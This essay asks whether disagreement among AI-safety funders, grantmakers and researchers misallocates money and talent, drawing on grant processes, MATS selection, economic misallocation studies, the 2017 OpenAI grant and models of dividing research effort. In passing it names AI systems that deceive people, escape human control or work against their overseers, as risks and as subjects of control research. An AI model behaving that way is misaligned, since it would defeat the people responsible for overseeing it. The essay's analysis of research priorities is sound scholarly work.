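# Does disagreement over AI-safety priorities misallocate funding and talent, and how could we tell?

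## Who decides where AI-safety money and people go

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Charitable donors, AI companies and governments pay for most of it, and the people who do it range from mathematicians to lobbyists. They have no agreed list of the harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (from invented facts to systems that escape human control) and systemic risks such as job losses and weakened human judgement. The previous year's edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2026 edition leaves to other bodies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) defines the field much more narrowly, as technical work to stop future AI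 systems from having large unintended bad effects. That excludes misuse, policy and efforts to make society more resilient. Totals for "AI safety spending" can therefore differ a good deal depending on the definition used.

AI-safety work takes several forms. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably act as their developers or users intend. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a model to find out why it produces a given output. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Security specialists protect models against theft and tampering. Governance researchers work out rules and institutions for the companies and governments that develop AI, and political advocates press legislators to adopt them. Some organisations recruit and train new researchers, work known as field-building.

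### The people who decide

Philanthropic funders rely on grantmakers, the staff or advisers who find, investigate and recommend projects. The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and also advises other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

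AI companies decide how many safety researchers to employ and what to ask of them. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up under 5 percent of staff at each of the five large developers it compared, and under 1 percent at one. But managers do not fully control what researchers work on. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

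Governments take part through institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which received over 300 applications in one grant round. More than 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed them, and the institute chose the final 20. Governments, philanthropies and companies also fund work together. The funders of the institute's alignment grants programme, *The Alignment Project*, include the Canadian government's equivalent institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and two companies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Universities decide whom to appoint and which doctoral students to admit, and a professor's outside grants often determine what those students study. Researchers choose which jobs to apply for and accept.

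All of these people bring a worldview to the decision, meaning a linked set of beliefs and values about which AI harms matter, how likely and how soon they are, and what would reduce them. Their worldview influences some stages more than others.

### One grant, from proposal to payment

Coefficient Giving's staff find most grantees themselves and call for proposals only occasionally, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. So if a small nonprofit wants to build tools for monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer, its chances there depend first on whether staff are looking for such tools. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) describes three sources of grants: outside proposals, renewals, and new organisations that staff think up to fill a gap and then find a founder for. As he and his colleagues at Coefficient Giving came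 to expect powerful AI sooner, they put more effort into creating organisations and closed a call for proposals to free the time, so their new forecast changed who could apply.

EA Funds, which set up a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 to make small, early grants, leans instead toward open applications. It argues that starting from a funder's view of what should exist works well for ideas someone already has in mind, while open applications turn up projects nobody thought to ask for.

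If the nonprofit gets a first conversation and the grant investigator likes what they hear, they write a short note for a senior colleague. Beliefs about which harms matter have a large influence at this point because there is little other information. The full investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. It covers what the group would do, why that would matter, what could go wrong, and how the group would use grants of different sizes. Two investigators could agree about the team, the budget and the software but disagree about why the work would matter.

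Senior staff then read a fuller case and decide, often within a week or two. They sometimes ask for a narrower project or add money for another hire, so their worldview can change a proposal as well as lead them to reject it. Certain senior staff can also recommend grants from a small pool of money without the standard approval, and there one person's view may be enough. After this decision, worldviews can hardly affect the outcome. Coefficient Giving sends its recommendation to a paying organisation, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, for legal checks, and over 99.5 percent of the grants that reached this point have been paid. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad. Worldviews can matter again at renewal, when staff review progress and make the case for funding again. A grantee that has met every target could still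 lose funding if the funder has changed its mind about the problem.

A good group can be short of money for reasons other than a funder's priorities. Muehlhauser explains that some groups want to rely less on a single funder, some are waiting for someone to have time to look at them, and some could use more money well but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for return on the next dollar. Of these reasons, only the last involves a ranking of problems.

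The same nonprofit would face different judges at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn sets out his priorities for each round. Speculators, whom he or the fund's advisers pick, can award an applicant a quick grant that guarantees it a place in the main round. Over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. Recommenders then judge the applications. The 2026 main round has six Recommenders for its general track, three for a track on AI and the concentration of authority, and three for a track on using AI to empower the disempowered.

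The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes the method. Each Recommender provides a marginal utility function for every application, in effect a curve showing how much good they think each further dollar would do there. Tallinn draws up his own curves, and everyone can adjust theirs during the round. Recommenders change from round to round, and the Fund tells repeat applicants that the new ones "may have different opinions". Unlike Coefficient Giving's procedure, which ends in one approved case, this one keeps the differences between judges visible as numbers.

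### One researcher, from training programme to job

EA Funds notes that applicants who cannot get a grant in time may have to take a PhD place, or a safer and possibly less useful job. Many newcomers start with a training programme rather than a grant. One of the best known is MATS, a fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with established researchers.

By the time someone applies to MATS, other people have already settled much of what they can work on. MATS picks advisers, the advisers rate would-be mentors, and the mentors choose fellows. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people offered to be mentors and asked for about 223 fellows in total, but MATS planned for 80. Twelve advisers from nonprofits, company safety teams, think-tanks and grantmaking organisations scored the would-be mentors from 1 to 10. MATS generally took those who averaged 7 or more, then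 added some who averaged between 5 and 7 for variety, partly to offset any bias among the advisers.

Interpretability researchers made up 28 percent of applicants to mentor at MATS but 18 percent of those accepted, while the share working on oversight and control rose from 21 to 29 percent. Six of the twelve advisers worked on interpretability, as many as worked on control, so favouritism towards their own fields does not readily explain the shift. The interpretability applicants may have been weaker mentors that year, or even specialists may have become less enthusiastic about the subject; the percentages are consistent with both. Funders' views also affect the selection. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS described its choice of mentors as "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders", and its 2024 donors included Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

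About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. On the track for experimental work, research skill counted for half of an applicant's score. MATS multiplied that half by 1.0 for experience directly relevant to the projects the person had applied for, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. An applicant with perfect research marks from a distant field would lose 20 points out of 100. Whoever decides what counts as distant is partly judging which skills the problem needs.

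Applicants to MATS also have a say in where people go. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, they could choose among seven tracks, from theory to policy, and then ranked the projects they wanted to join while mentors ranked the applicants. Two of the tracks, one on biosecurity and one on founding organisations and field-building, were first offered in the autumn 2026 programme. A year earlier, an applicant who believed the field mostly lacked founders would have had no founding track to choose.

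MATS reports that about three-quarters of its fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. In a 2025 MATS survey, alumni most often credited the programme with better research skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30), followed by professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The more successful alumni were probably more likely to reply. Still, a mentor's network presumably makes some opportunities easier to get than others, so the advisers' ratings may continue to affect careers well after the fellowship ends.

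Finally, graduates decide where to work. A graduate who thinks the leading companies will build dangerous systems whatever anyone else does has a reason to join a company's safety team. But if she thinks good safety staff mainly help a company move faster, she has a reason to stay away and might prefer a government institute at lower pay.

### Comparing problems

Many of these choices rely, explicitly or not, on a method called cause prioritisation. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* presents it to people planning their careers, and the same steps can also be used to compare projects within one area. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, Open Philanthropy first created the framework, so the field's largest funder and its best-known careers adviser reason in much the same way.

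The method asks about a problem's size (how much harm it does), its tractability (how far extra effort would help) and its neglectedness (how little effort it already gets). 80,000 Hours now defines tractability as the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve, which might be 10 percent or more where progress is easy and 1 percent where it is slow. With that definition the three parts multiply into an estimate of what extra money achieves:

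good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

In a hypothetical example, problem A does 1,000 units of harm and gets $100 million a year. Doubling its budget would solve 5 percent of the problem, so the extra $100 million would prevent 50 units of harm, or half a unit per million dollars. Problem B does only 200 units of harm, and doubling its budget would solve just 2 percent of it. But that budget is $4 million, so the extra $4 million would prevent 4 units, or one unit per million dollars. An extra dollar prevents twice as much harm when spent on B, even though B is smaller and harder to solve, because B has so little funding to begin with.

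The arithmetic for comparing priorities is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate because nobody can measure the size of a catastrophe that has not happened. Even neglectedness depends on whether a company's work on making its chatbot refuse bad requests counts as alignment work.

### Three disagreements

Experts disagree about which AI harms matter most. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think that loss of control over AI could plausibly end in human extinction. Others find this implausible, either because they think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because they think monitoring would catch the danger in time. The leaders of the five companies in Arb Research's comparison have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at from about zero to 25 percent. A funder who puts the chance near 25 percent might pay for research on deception by AI models, while one who gives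 more weight to harms already documented might pay for help for victims of AI-made intimate images.

They also disagree about how soon the worst harms could come. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically, for instance if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The dates the company leaders gave for fully automating that research ranged from mid-2027 to as late as 2035. A funder who expects this in 2027 would back an experienced team with a nearly finished tool, while one who expects it in 2035 could sensibly pay for five-year doctorates.

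Two funders who agree about what the harm is and when it will come can still disagree about the remedy. Arb Research describes a common approach at AI companies of adjusting models until they behave well. Supporters of this approach assume, among other things, that progress will be fairly smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Researchers on AI control start from nearly the opposite assumption, that early powerful systems may be working against their overseers, and ask how to get useful work out of them anyway. One funder might pay for control research, while the other, who trusts no technical fix, pays for a campaign to limit what companies are allowed to build.

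These differences need not do any damage. Several funders with different beliefs may support a wider range of work than one committee would. But they may also leave unfunded some work that all of them would want, or back the wrong project because they have misunderstood each other's terms. The question is whether these differences put money and people in the wrong place, and what we would have to observe to know.

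## What counts as misallocation, and when confusion causes it

Resources are misallocated when someone could redistribute them, without adding any, to do more good by a stated standard. The standard has to come first because two funders with different worldviews can reach opposite conclusions about the same list of grants without either making an arithmetic mistake. To show misallocation, a critic also has to name a better use for the same money. Showing that a project did little good, or that a serious problem gets little money, is not enough.

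### Testing a budget

Suppose a funder divides a fixed budget between two areas of work, x and y. The best projects in each area get money first, so each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before. If the last dollar in x does less good than another dollar would do in y, the funder gains by moving it. As money moves, the next dollar in y becomes less valuable and the next dollar in x becomes more valuable, so the gains shrink until they reach zero. Write f(x) for the good that x dollars do in the first area and g(y) for the good that y dollars do in the second. With x + y fixed, the best split satisfies

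f′(x) = g′(y)

where f′ and g′ are the marginal values, meaning the good done by the next dollar as opposed to the average good done so far. Krugman and Wells teach the same rule in their economics textbook with a shopper who buys clams and potatoes. The shopper gets the most from a limited budget when the last dollar spent on each food brings equal satisfaction.

The rule applies to an interior split, where both areas get something. If even the first dollar in y would do less good than the last dollar in x, the funder should give y nothing, and the marginal values will stay unequal. The rule doesn't require equal budgets, since one area may deserve ten times as much as another before their marginal values are equal. The curves that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders draw for each applicant are estimates of these marginal values. Any grantmaker who requires the next dollar to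 do the same minimum amount of good in every area is applying the rule.

Comparing what the next dollar would achieve can mislead when benefits don't grow gradually with funding. A research team may need $2 million a year to operate at all. Until it has that sum, an extra dollar achieves nothing, although the full $2 million might be the best use of the money. In such cases, a funder has to compare whole projects.

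Increasing returns are a bigger problem for this test. Suppose each dollar in an area does more good than the last, so that spending x million dollars on one area and y million on the other does x² + y² units of good. If the funder splits $100 million equally, the next dollar does the same good in both areas and the budget passes the test. But the total is 5,000, the lowest any split can give, while putting everything into either area would give 10,000. A new research field might work a little like this early on, if its first few members have nobody to check their results or train their successors.

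Projects can also depend on each other. A test that detects deception by AI models may do little good unless a law or company policy obliges someone to act on the result, and such a rule may do little without a reliable test. A funder who assesses each project alone could sensibly reject both and miss the value of funding them together.

### Factories and diseases

Economists have tried to measure misallocation in manufacturing, where output at least has a price. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) explains the idea with two firms that use identical technology. One has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state bank, while the other pays high interest to informal lenders. Each firm invests until another unit of capital earns only what it costs to borrow, so the favoured firm holds capital that earns very little. Total output would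 rise if some of that capital moved to the other firm.

Hsieh and Klenow looked for gaps of this kind in data on tens of thousands of Indian plants and more than 100,000 each in China and the United States. In their model, a more productive plant should grow larger, but only until its falling prices reduce the return on additional capital and labour to the level at other plants. Any remaining gap indicates misallocation. They calculated that if the gaps in China and India had been no larger than those in the United States, manufacturers would have produced 30–50 percent more in China and 40–60 percent more in India with the same capital and labour.

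Hsieh and Klenow used the United States as a benchmark because their method found waste there too. Closing every gap would apparently have raised American productivity by 30–43 percent, though they suspected that bad data and costs missing from their model explained some of this. In *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2021) corrected for measurement error, which cut the potential gain by 60 percent for the United States and 20 percent for India. Measurement is difficult partly because nobody observes marginal returns directly. Hsieh and Klenow inferred them from averages, such as revenue per worker, using assumptions about how factories turn inputs into output and how customers respond to prices. When they assumed that customers switch more easily between products, China's gain from closing every gap in 2005 rose from 87 to 184 percent. Someone who compares AI-safety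 projects by papers per dollar also has only an average, and has no prices to help convert it to a marginal value.

Medical research is a closer parallel, since its funders also choose among harms. They have a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which counts a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) compared DALYs with spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on 29 conditions. In 2006, disease burden explained 33 percent of the variation in funding, down from 39 percent a decade earlier. AIDS got about $2.5 billion more than its burden would predict, and depression $719 million less. These predictions come from the NIH's own spending pattern, so an "underfunded" condition is one that gets less than that pattern predicts. Another dollar of research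 on such a condition could still do less good than another dollar of research on AIDS.

*The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) found a weaker link in data from 1994 to 2019. DALYs accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in funding on average, even without HIV/AIDS, the most extreme case. Some of the difference is probably because Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of very large values, and Carter and Gevorkian did not. Carter and Gevorkian concluded that the NIH had long allocated its money inefficiently.

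Burden alone cannot support that conclusion, as a simple model shows. Lichtenberg (2001), in *The Allocation of Publicly Funded Biomedical Research*, considers two equally severe diseases with N₁ and N₂ patients. The chance of finding a cure is Xᵅ, where X is the research money for that disease and α lies between 0 and 1, so returns diminish. To cure the most people, a funder with a fixed budget should choose

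X₁/X₂ = (N₁/N₂)^(1/(1−α))

If α is one half, a disease with twice as many patients should get four times the money, so even equal spending per patient would be inefficient. Lichtenberg then lets research productivity vary by disease. If a given sum buys half the chance of a cure for the more common disease, the two effects cancel and both diseases should get the same amount. A well-run budget could therefore show little correlation between burden and funding. Lichtenberg judged the actual allocation "pretty close" to the best one under his framework. But he had no measure of research productivity either, so his favourable verdict is about as hard to accept as the unfavourable one.

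Harold Varmus, then director of the NIH, told Congress in 1999 that disease burden was one of five funding criteria, along with scientific quality, promising opportunities, a varied portfolio, and the upkeep of laboratories and training. He had an interest in defending his agency's discretion, but he gave a good example of why spending totals for a disease can be incomplete. New AIDS treatments had grown out of much earlier cancer research on viruses in chickens and mice, which nobody at the time could have counted as AIDS spending.

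A mismatch can also shrink without researchers changing what they study. *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) matched 8.6 million papers to the worldwide burden of disease. The gap between research and burden halved between 1999 and 2019, largely because the burden of infectious disease fell, while researchers barely changed their mix of topics. By the paper's stated standard, that research should follow burden, allocation improved. But its measure doesn't show whether the next research dollar went to a better place in 2019 than in 1999.

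### One budget, two worldviews

AI safety lacks even a common unit like the DALY, because people with different worldviews disagree about the size of the harms. A small example shows how much we can still work out without one. Suppose a field has $100 million to divide between two areas, whose budgets in millions of dollars are x and y. People with worldview A value a split at 3 ln x + ln y, and people with worldview B value it at ln x + 3 ln y. The natural logarithm, ln, is a simple way to represent diminishing returns, since every doubling of an area's budget adds the same amount of good.

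Under worldview A, the next dollar is worth 3/x in the first area and 1/y in the second. These are equal when x is three times y, so holders of A want to spend $75 million on the first area and $25 million on the second. By the same reasoning, holders of B want $25 million for the first and $75 million for the second.

The scores mean little on their own, so the table converts them into money. For each split of the $100 million, it gives the smaller budget that would do the same good if someone allocated it exactly as that worldview recommends.

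| Split (x/y, $ million) | Equivalent budget on worldview A | Equivalent budget on worldview B |
|---|---|---|
| 10/90 | $30 million | $91 million |
| 25/75 | $58 million | $100 million |
| 50/50 | $88 million | $88 million |
| 75/25 | $100 million | $58 million |

Between 25/75 and 75/25, any move that pleases one side displeases the other. At 10/90, both sides think the next dollar would do more good in x than in y. Holders of A value that dollar at 0.3 in x and 0.01 in y, and holders of B value it at 0.1 and 0.03. Both would prefer 25/75. So 10/90 is misallocation on every view, meaning that some change would improve it according to every competing worldview. But holders of B would rather stay at 10/90 than go all the way to 50/50.

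Unequal funding is therefore weak evidence of misallocation. At 75/25, one area gets three times as much as the other, yet no change would satisfy both sides. A complaint from one side is also weak evidence, even if it is well founded. At 25/75, holders of A can say, correctly by their own standard, that the field is wasting 42 percent of its money, while holders of B can answer that it is wasting none. Better evidence would be agreement on which way to move money among people who otherwise disagree about a great deal. Real budgets probably contain more cases like this than the example does, since both sides would object to paying two teams for the same software.

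Adding the two scores together can't settle which split is best, because the scale of each score is arbitrary. With the formulas as written, the total is highest at 50/50. If we multiply B's formula by ten, its holders still want the same things, but the highest total moves to about 30/70. Anyone who says that the field as a whole misallocates its money, and means more than that every side could do better, has to say how much weight each worldview deserves.

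### When confusion costs something

People who hold A and B have a priority disagreement if they would still want different splits after agreeing on terms, checking the facts and understanding each other's arguments. (Surveys of experts give some idea of how much disagreement remains after these steps.) They have a priority confusion if the difference, or one person's uncertainty, comes from unclear terms, unfamiliar arguments or mistaken facts. Many real differences will be a mixture of the two. For example, two funders who start $50 million apart might still be $20 million apart after a long conversation.

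Confusion about a definition can reverse a ranking. In the earlier comparison of two problems, the smaller one got $4 million a year, and an extra million there prevented one unit of harm, against half a unit for the larger problem. Suppose a grantmaker also counts $36 million that companies spend on teaching chatbots to refuse bad requests, because people call that work "alignment" too, although it does nothing for the smaller problem. If the grantmaker now believes the smaller problem gets $40 million, but still assumes that doubling its budget would solve 2 percent of it, they will estimate that an extra million prevents only a tenth of a unit of harm. Funding the larger problem then looks five times as effective as funding the smaller one, when it is actually half as effective.

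If the grantmaker then funds the larger problem instead, this is misdirecting confusion, meaning that it changes where money or people go and clearing it up would move them. If a colleague catches the error in time, or the money was only ever available for the larger problem, the grantmaker was still confused, but the confusion didn't change where the money went. Confusion can also produce false agreement. Two funders may both promise to support "alignment", mean different things by it, and discover that they disagree when they discuss it. Clearing up a field's confusions could well leave it with more open disagreement than before.

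The cost of a confusion is

loss = value of the informed choice − value of the actual choice

with both choices judged by the decision-maker's own values and the better information. Suppose a holder of A controls the whole $100 million and, through some misunderstanding, splits it 50/50 instead of 75/25. By A's formula the informed choice scores 16.17 and the actual one 15.65, a loss of 0.52. Changing a well-placed budget from $100 million to M million changes the score by 4 ln(M/100), and setting that equal to −0.52 gives an M of about 88. The confused funder's $100 million does what $88 million would have done if well placed, a loss of about 12 percent. Had the funder chosen 75/25 anyway, the loss would be zero, however muddled the reasons.

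Small errors in allocation do disproportionately little harm. A 70/30 split puts $5 million in the wrong area and loses only about 0.6 percent, while the 50/50 split misplaces five times as much and loses about twenty times as much. This is because, close to the best split, the next dollar does nearly the same good in either area. A survey could therefore find widespread confusion among researchers and grantmakers even though the loss might be tiny. Estimating the loss requires knowing how much money would move without the confusion.

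The formula also gives the most a funder should pay for advice that corrects the mistake, which is about $12 million in this example. The mistake causes a loss only by the funder's own standard. Holders of B would welcome it, because on their view it raises the value of the $100 million from $58 million to $88 million. Clearing up a confusion helps the confused person get what they want, which others may not want.

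### The OpenAI grant of 2017

A choice is informed if it uses what people could have known at the time. Suppose a funder can either prevent 50 units of harm for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of preventing 1,000. The gamble prevents 100 units on average, so it is the better decision if the funder cares only about the average. But nine times out of ten it prevents nothing, so a critic who looks only at results will usually call it a mistake.

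A grant that people still argue about shows how hard it is to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. Open Philanthropy's published case, *OpenAI General Support* (2017), rested mainly on influence. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It said it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact.

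Later critics say that OpenAI helped start a race toward dangerous AI, that the grant encouraged safety-minded people to work there, and that the influence did not last. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which by then included former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

These are criticisms of the outcome, so a critic would have to show what OpenAI would have done without the grant. The grant was about 3 percent of the billion dollars OpenAI expected to have. A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* says it is a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without it. The same person says that Karnofsky pressed the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but admits that it is hard to show what difference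 any board member makes. That difficulty weakens both the claim that the grant did great harm and the claim that the seat was worth having.

Benjamin Ross Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* raised a different objection soon after the grant. It argued that $30 million was a small sum to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have been getting something else in return, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public backing for it as a safety venture. Open Philanthropy could have considered this in 2017, so it is relevant to judging the decision. The grant write-up lists added legitimacy for safety research as a benefit but does not discuss whether backing a leading developer might speed up dangerous AI, which is a serious omission. Someone may still have considered that risk, because the write-up is a summary and Open Philanthropy said that its full reasoning on the grant's size would be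 too difficult to communicate. Internal notes from the time would be much better evidence. If they showed that nobody had considered the risk, the decision was careless, even if the grant later turned out well.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a reason to check the judgement more carefully, but they do not show what an unconnected grantmaker would have decided.

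The grant was a misallocation only if there was a better use for the $30 million, including saving it for later. If the grant did more harm than good, any harmless use would have been better. If it did more good than harm, the critic has to point to a project that would have done even more good. To call the decision bad as well, the critic also has to show that Open Philanthropy could have recognised that project in 2017.

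Confusion is even harder to establish. Open Philanthropy recorded that OpenAI had initially emphasized distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements with OpenAI but expected that some might appear. Confusion would have misdirected the grant if Open Philanthropy had misread OpenAI's intentions and would have refused the grant or asked for firmer terms had it understood them. The write-up reads more like a deliberate bet on people whose starting assumptions Open Philanthropy knew were different from its own.

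## The view that disagreement improves the allocation

Some philosophers and grantmakers think a field as a whole allocates funding and talent better when its members disagree. If nobody knows which approach will work, people who act on the same best guess will all pursue one approach and leave good alternatives untried.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

The usual starting point is Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which is about how scientists should divide themselves between rival theories. In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and by 1804 they had abandoned the theory. Suppose that at some point the evidence had made one theory 51 percent likely and its rival 49 percent, as in an example from *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*. If every chemist had worked on the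 likelier theory, nobody would have worked on the other.

Kitcher treats researchers as a resource. Each approach has a return function, which gives the chance of success for any number of people working on it, and the community wants the division with the best overall chance. Suppose ten researchers want a reliable way to detect deception by AI models. They can study a model's internal workings or its behaviour. Only one of these approaches can work, and the evidence favours internals by 60 percent to 40. On the approach that can work, each researcher has a separate 20 percent chance of finding the method. If n of the ten study internals, the field succeeds with probability

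0.6 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

| Researchers on internals/behaviour | Chance that the field finds a method |
|---|---|
| 10/0 | 54% |
| 7/3 | 67% |
| 6/4 | 68% |
| 4/6 | 65% |
| 2/8 | 55% |

The tenth person on internals adds less than 2 percentage points to the field's chance of success, while the first person on behaviour adds 8. If six of the researchers expect internals to work and four expect behaviour to work, they reach the best split without anyone planning it. Even a 2/8 split does slightly better than unanimity.

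A planner who knew the odds could get the same result by assigning people to approaches. Kitcher asked whether researchers who agree about the evidence might spread out without a planner, and one of his answers is that ambition could lead them to. Suppose everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of getting the credit. With six researchers on internals and four on behaviour, each has a 7.4 percent chance of credit on internals and a 5.9 percent chance on behaviour, so somebody switches to internals. With seven and three, the chances are 6.8 and 6.5 percent, and nobody else gains by moving. Researchers who want only credit therefore give the field a 67 percent chance of success, compared with 54 percent if they all work on the approach the evidence favours. *Research Motivations* raises the worry that people who seek glory may also publish fraudulent results, which Kitcher hardly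 discusses.

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way to allocate effort. A second team's success usually adds little for society, so it receives almost no credit. A researcher who wants credit therefore has to consider how likely they are to succeed where nobody else has, which is close to what society needs them to consider.

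Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, replies that this argument assumes the first result is sound. The same rule discourages people from repeating each other's experiments, so errors can survive. This is a serious problem in AI safety, because a company might rely on a test for deception that only one team has ever tried. Much of the field's work also isn't a race to a single discovery. For example, every AI developer needs its own security staff, even if a competitor already has some.

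Researchers also can't switch approaches as easily as they do in the model. Viola (2015) points out this difficulty in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* and concludes that institutions have to plan training and recruitment well. MATS is one of the institutions that would have to do this planning for AI safety, and it marks down applicants whose experience is distant from a project.

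The researchers in Kitcher's model know which approaches exist. Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) drops that assumption. In its simulation, each point on a landscape is a research approach, and the point's height is the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Scientists know only about the approaches near their own. Some ignore what others have found, some follow where others have been, and "mavericks" avoid approaches that others have already tried. Groups of followers did worse than groups whose members ignored each other's findings, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. In mixed groups, the mavericks also made the followers more productive.

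Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found errors in the work behind this argument for contrarians. They showed that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and concluded that Weisberg and Muldoon had not established any reason to divide the work. They also extended the model to more complicated landscapes, where they found reason to doubt that scientists gain much by learning from each other. That result gives some support to independent judgement, but none to the idea that AI safety needs a quota of contrarians.

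Kitcher's argument seems to me the stronger one, because it depends on little more than uncertainty and diminishing returns. But all ten researchers in his model want the same thing. If one funder thinks deception by AI models is the main danger and another thinks it hardly matters, they aren't trying to maximise the chance of the same outcome. The model therefore supports disagreement about remedies and forecasts much better than disagreement about values.

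### Splitting a budget between worldviews

Open Philanthropy faced disagreements about values as well as facts. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained why it put significant money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, rather than only the most likely one. These worldviews favoured entirely different causes, such as helping the global poor, improving the lives of farm animals and preventing global catastrophes.

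He began with the case against doing so. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages could spare over 200 hens per dollar, which Karnofsky roughly converted to one cent per hen-year. If a hen-year matters as much as a human year, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human year matters 100 times as much, they still do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter, they do none. The two causes are very unlikely to do about the same amount of good per dollar, so one is probably a far better use of the money. Philanthropists also have less reason than investors to spread their risk, because backing the wrong cause doesn't bankrupt them.

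Karnofsky's answer depends on diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes like these, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten worldviews, and the first unit spent on the best worldview does 5 points of good, while the first unit spent on any other does 1. Spending all ten units on the best worldview does 10 points of good, and spending one unit on each does 5 + 9 = 14.

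The best split is uneven, though. If returns diminish at that same rate at every scale, the funder should give the best worldview ten times as much as each of the others, or about 53 percent of the budget, for a total of nearly 16 points. That share is very sensitive to how much better the best worldview is. If it were 100 times as good as the others, it should get almost 99 percent.

Karnofsky accepted that his argument works only if the worldviews have roughly similar expected value, which some people deny. They think the long-term future matters so much that a funder should concentrate on it even if the arguments for doing so are more than 99 percent likely to be wrong. Karnofsky replied that he was uncertain about the whole method of calculating expected value, and that all things considered he thought of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark". He admitted that he found this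 kind of uncertainty hard to model. This judgement is the weakest step in his argument, because the recommended allocation can range from a fairly even spread to near-total concentration depending on the ratio between the worldviews' expected values, which nobody can measure.

Karnofsky also gave an argument that doesn't require comparing worldviews on one scale. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever gets the money will support everyone's favourite cause up to the point of strongly diminishing returns. He estimates that the rich one loses about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while the others gain a great deal. This is a reason to be fair to people with other values, whether or not they are right.

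A funder that employs specialists in several causes can also change direction quickly. At the end of 2016 Open Philanthropy thought its last dollar would do more good than a gift made then to GiveWell's top charities. It had held a different view a year earlier, and it called the new one a "very tentative, unstable guess". Karnofsky added that working on several long shots helps a funder learn whether its judgement is any good, since a funder with only one may never see a success. He didn't think any of this applied to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause was best.

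None of these arguments establishes how much each worldview should get. Karnofsky's *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018) proposed dividing the capital into "buckets", one for each worldview. Each bucket's size would depend on how plausible the worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and "fairness agreements" between worldviews. A critic can still object that a worldview gets nothing if none of the funder's own staff find it plausible.

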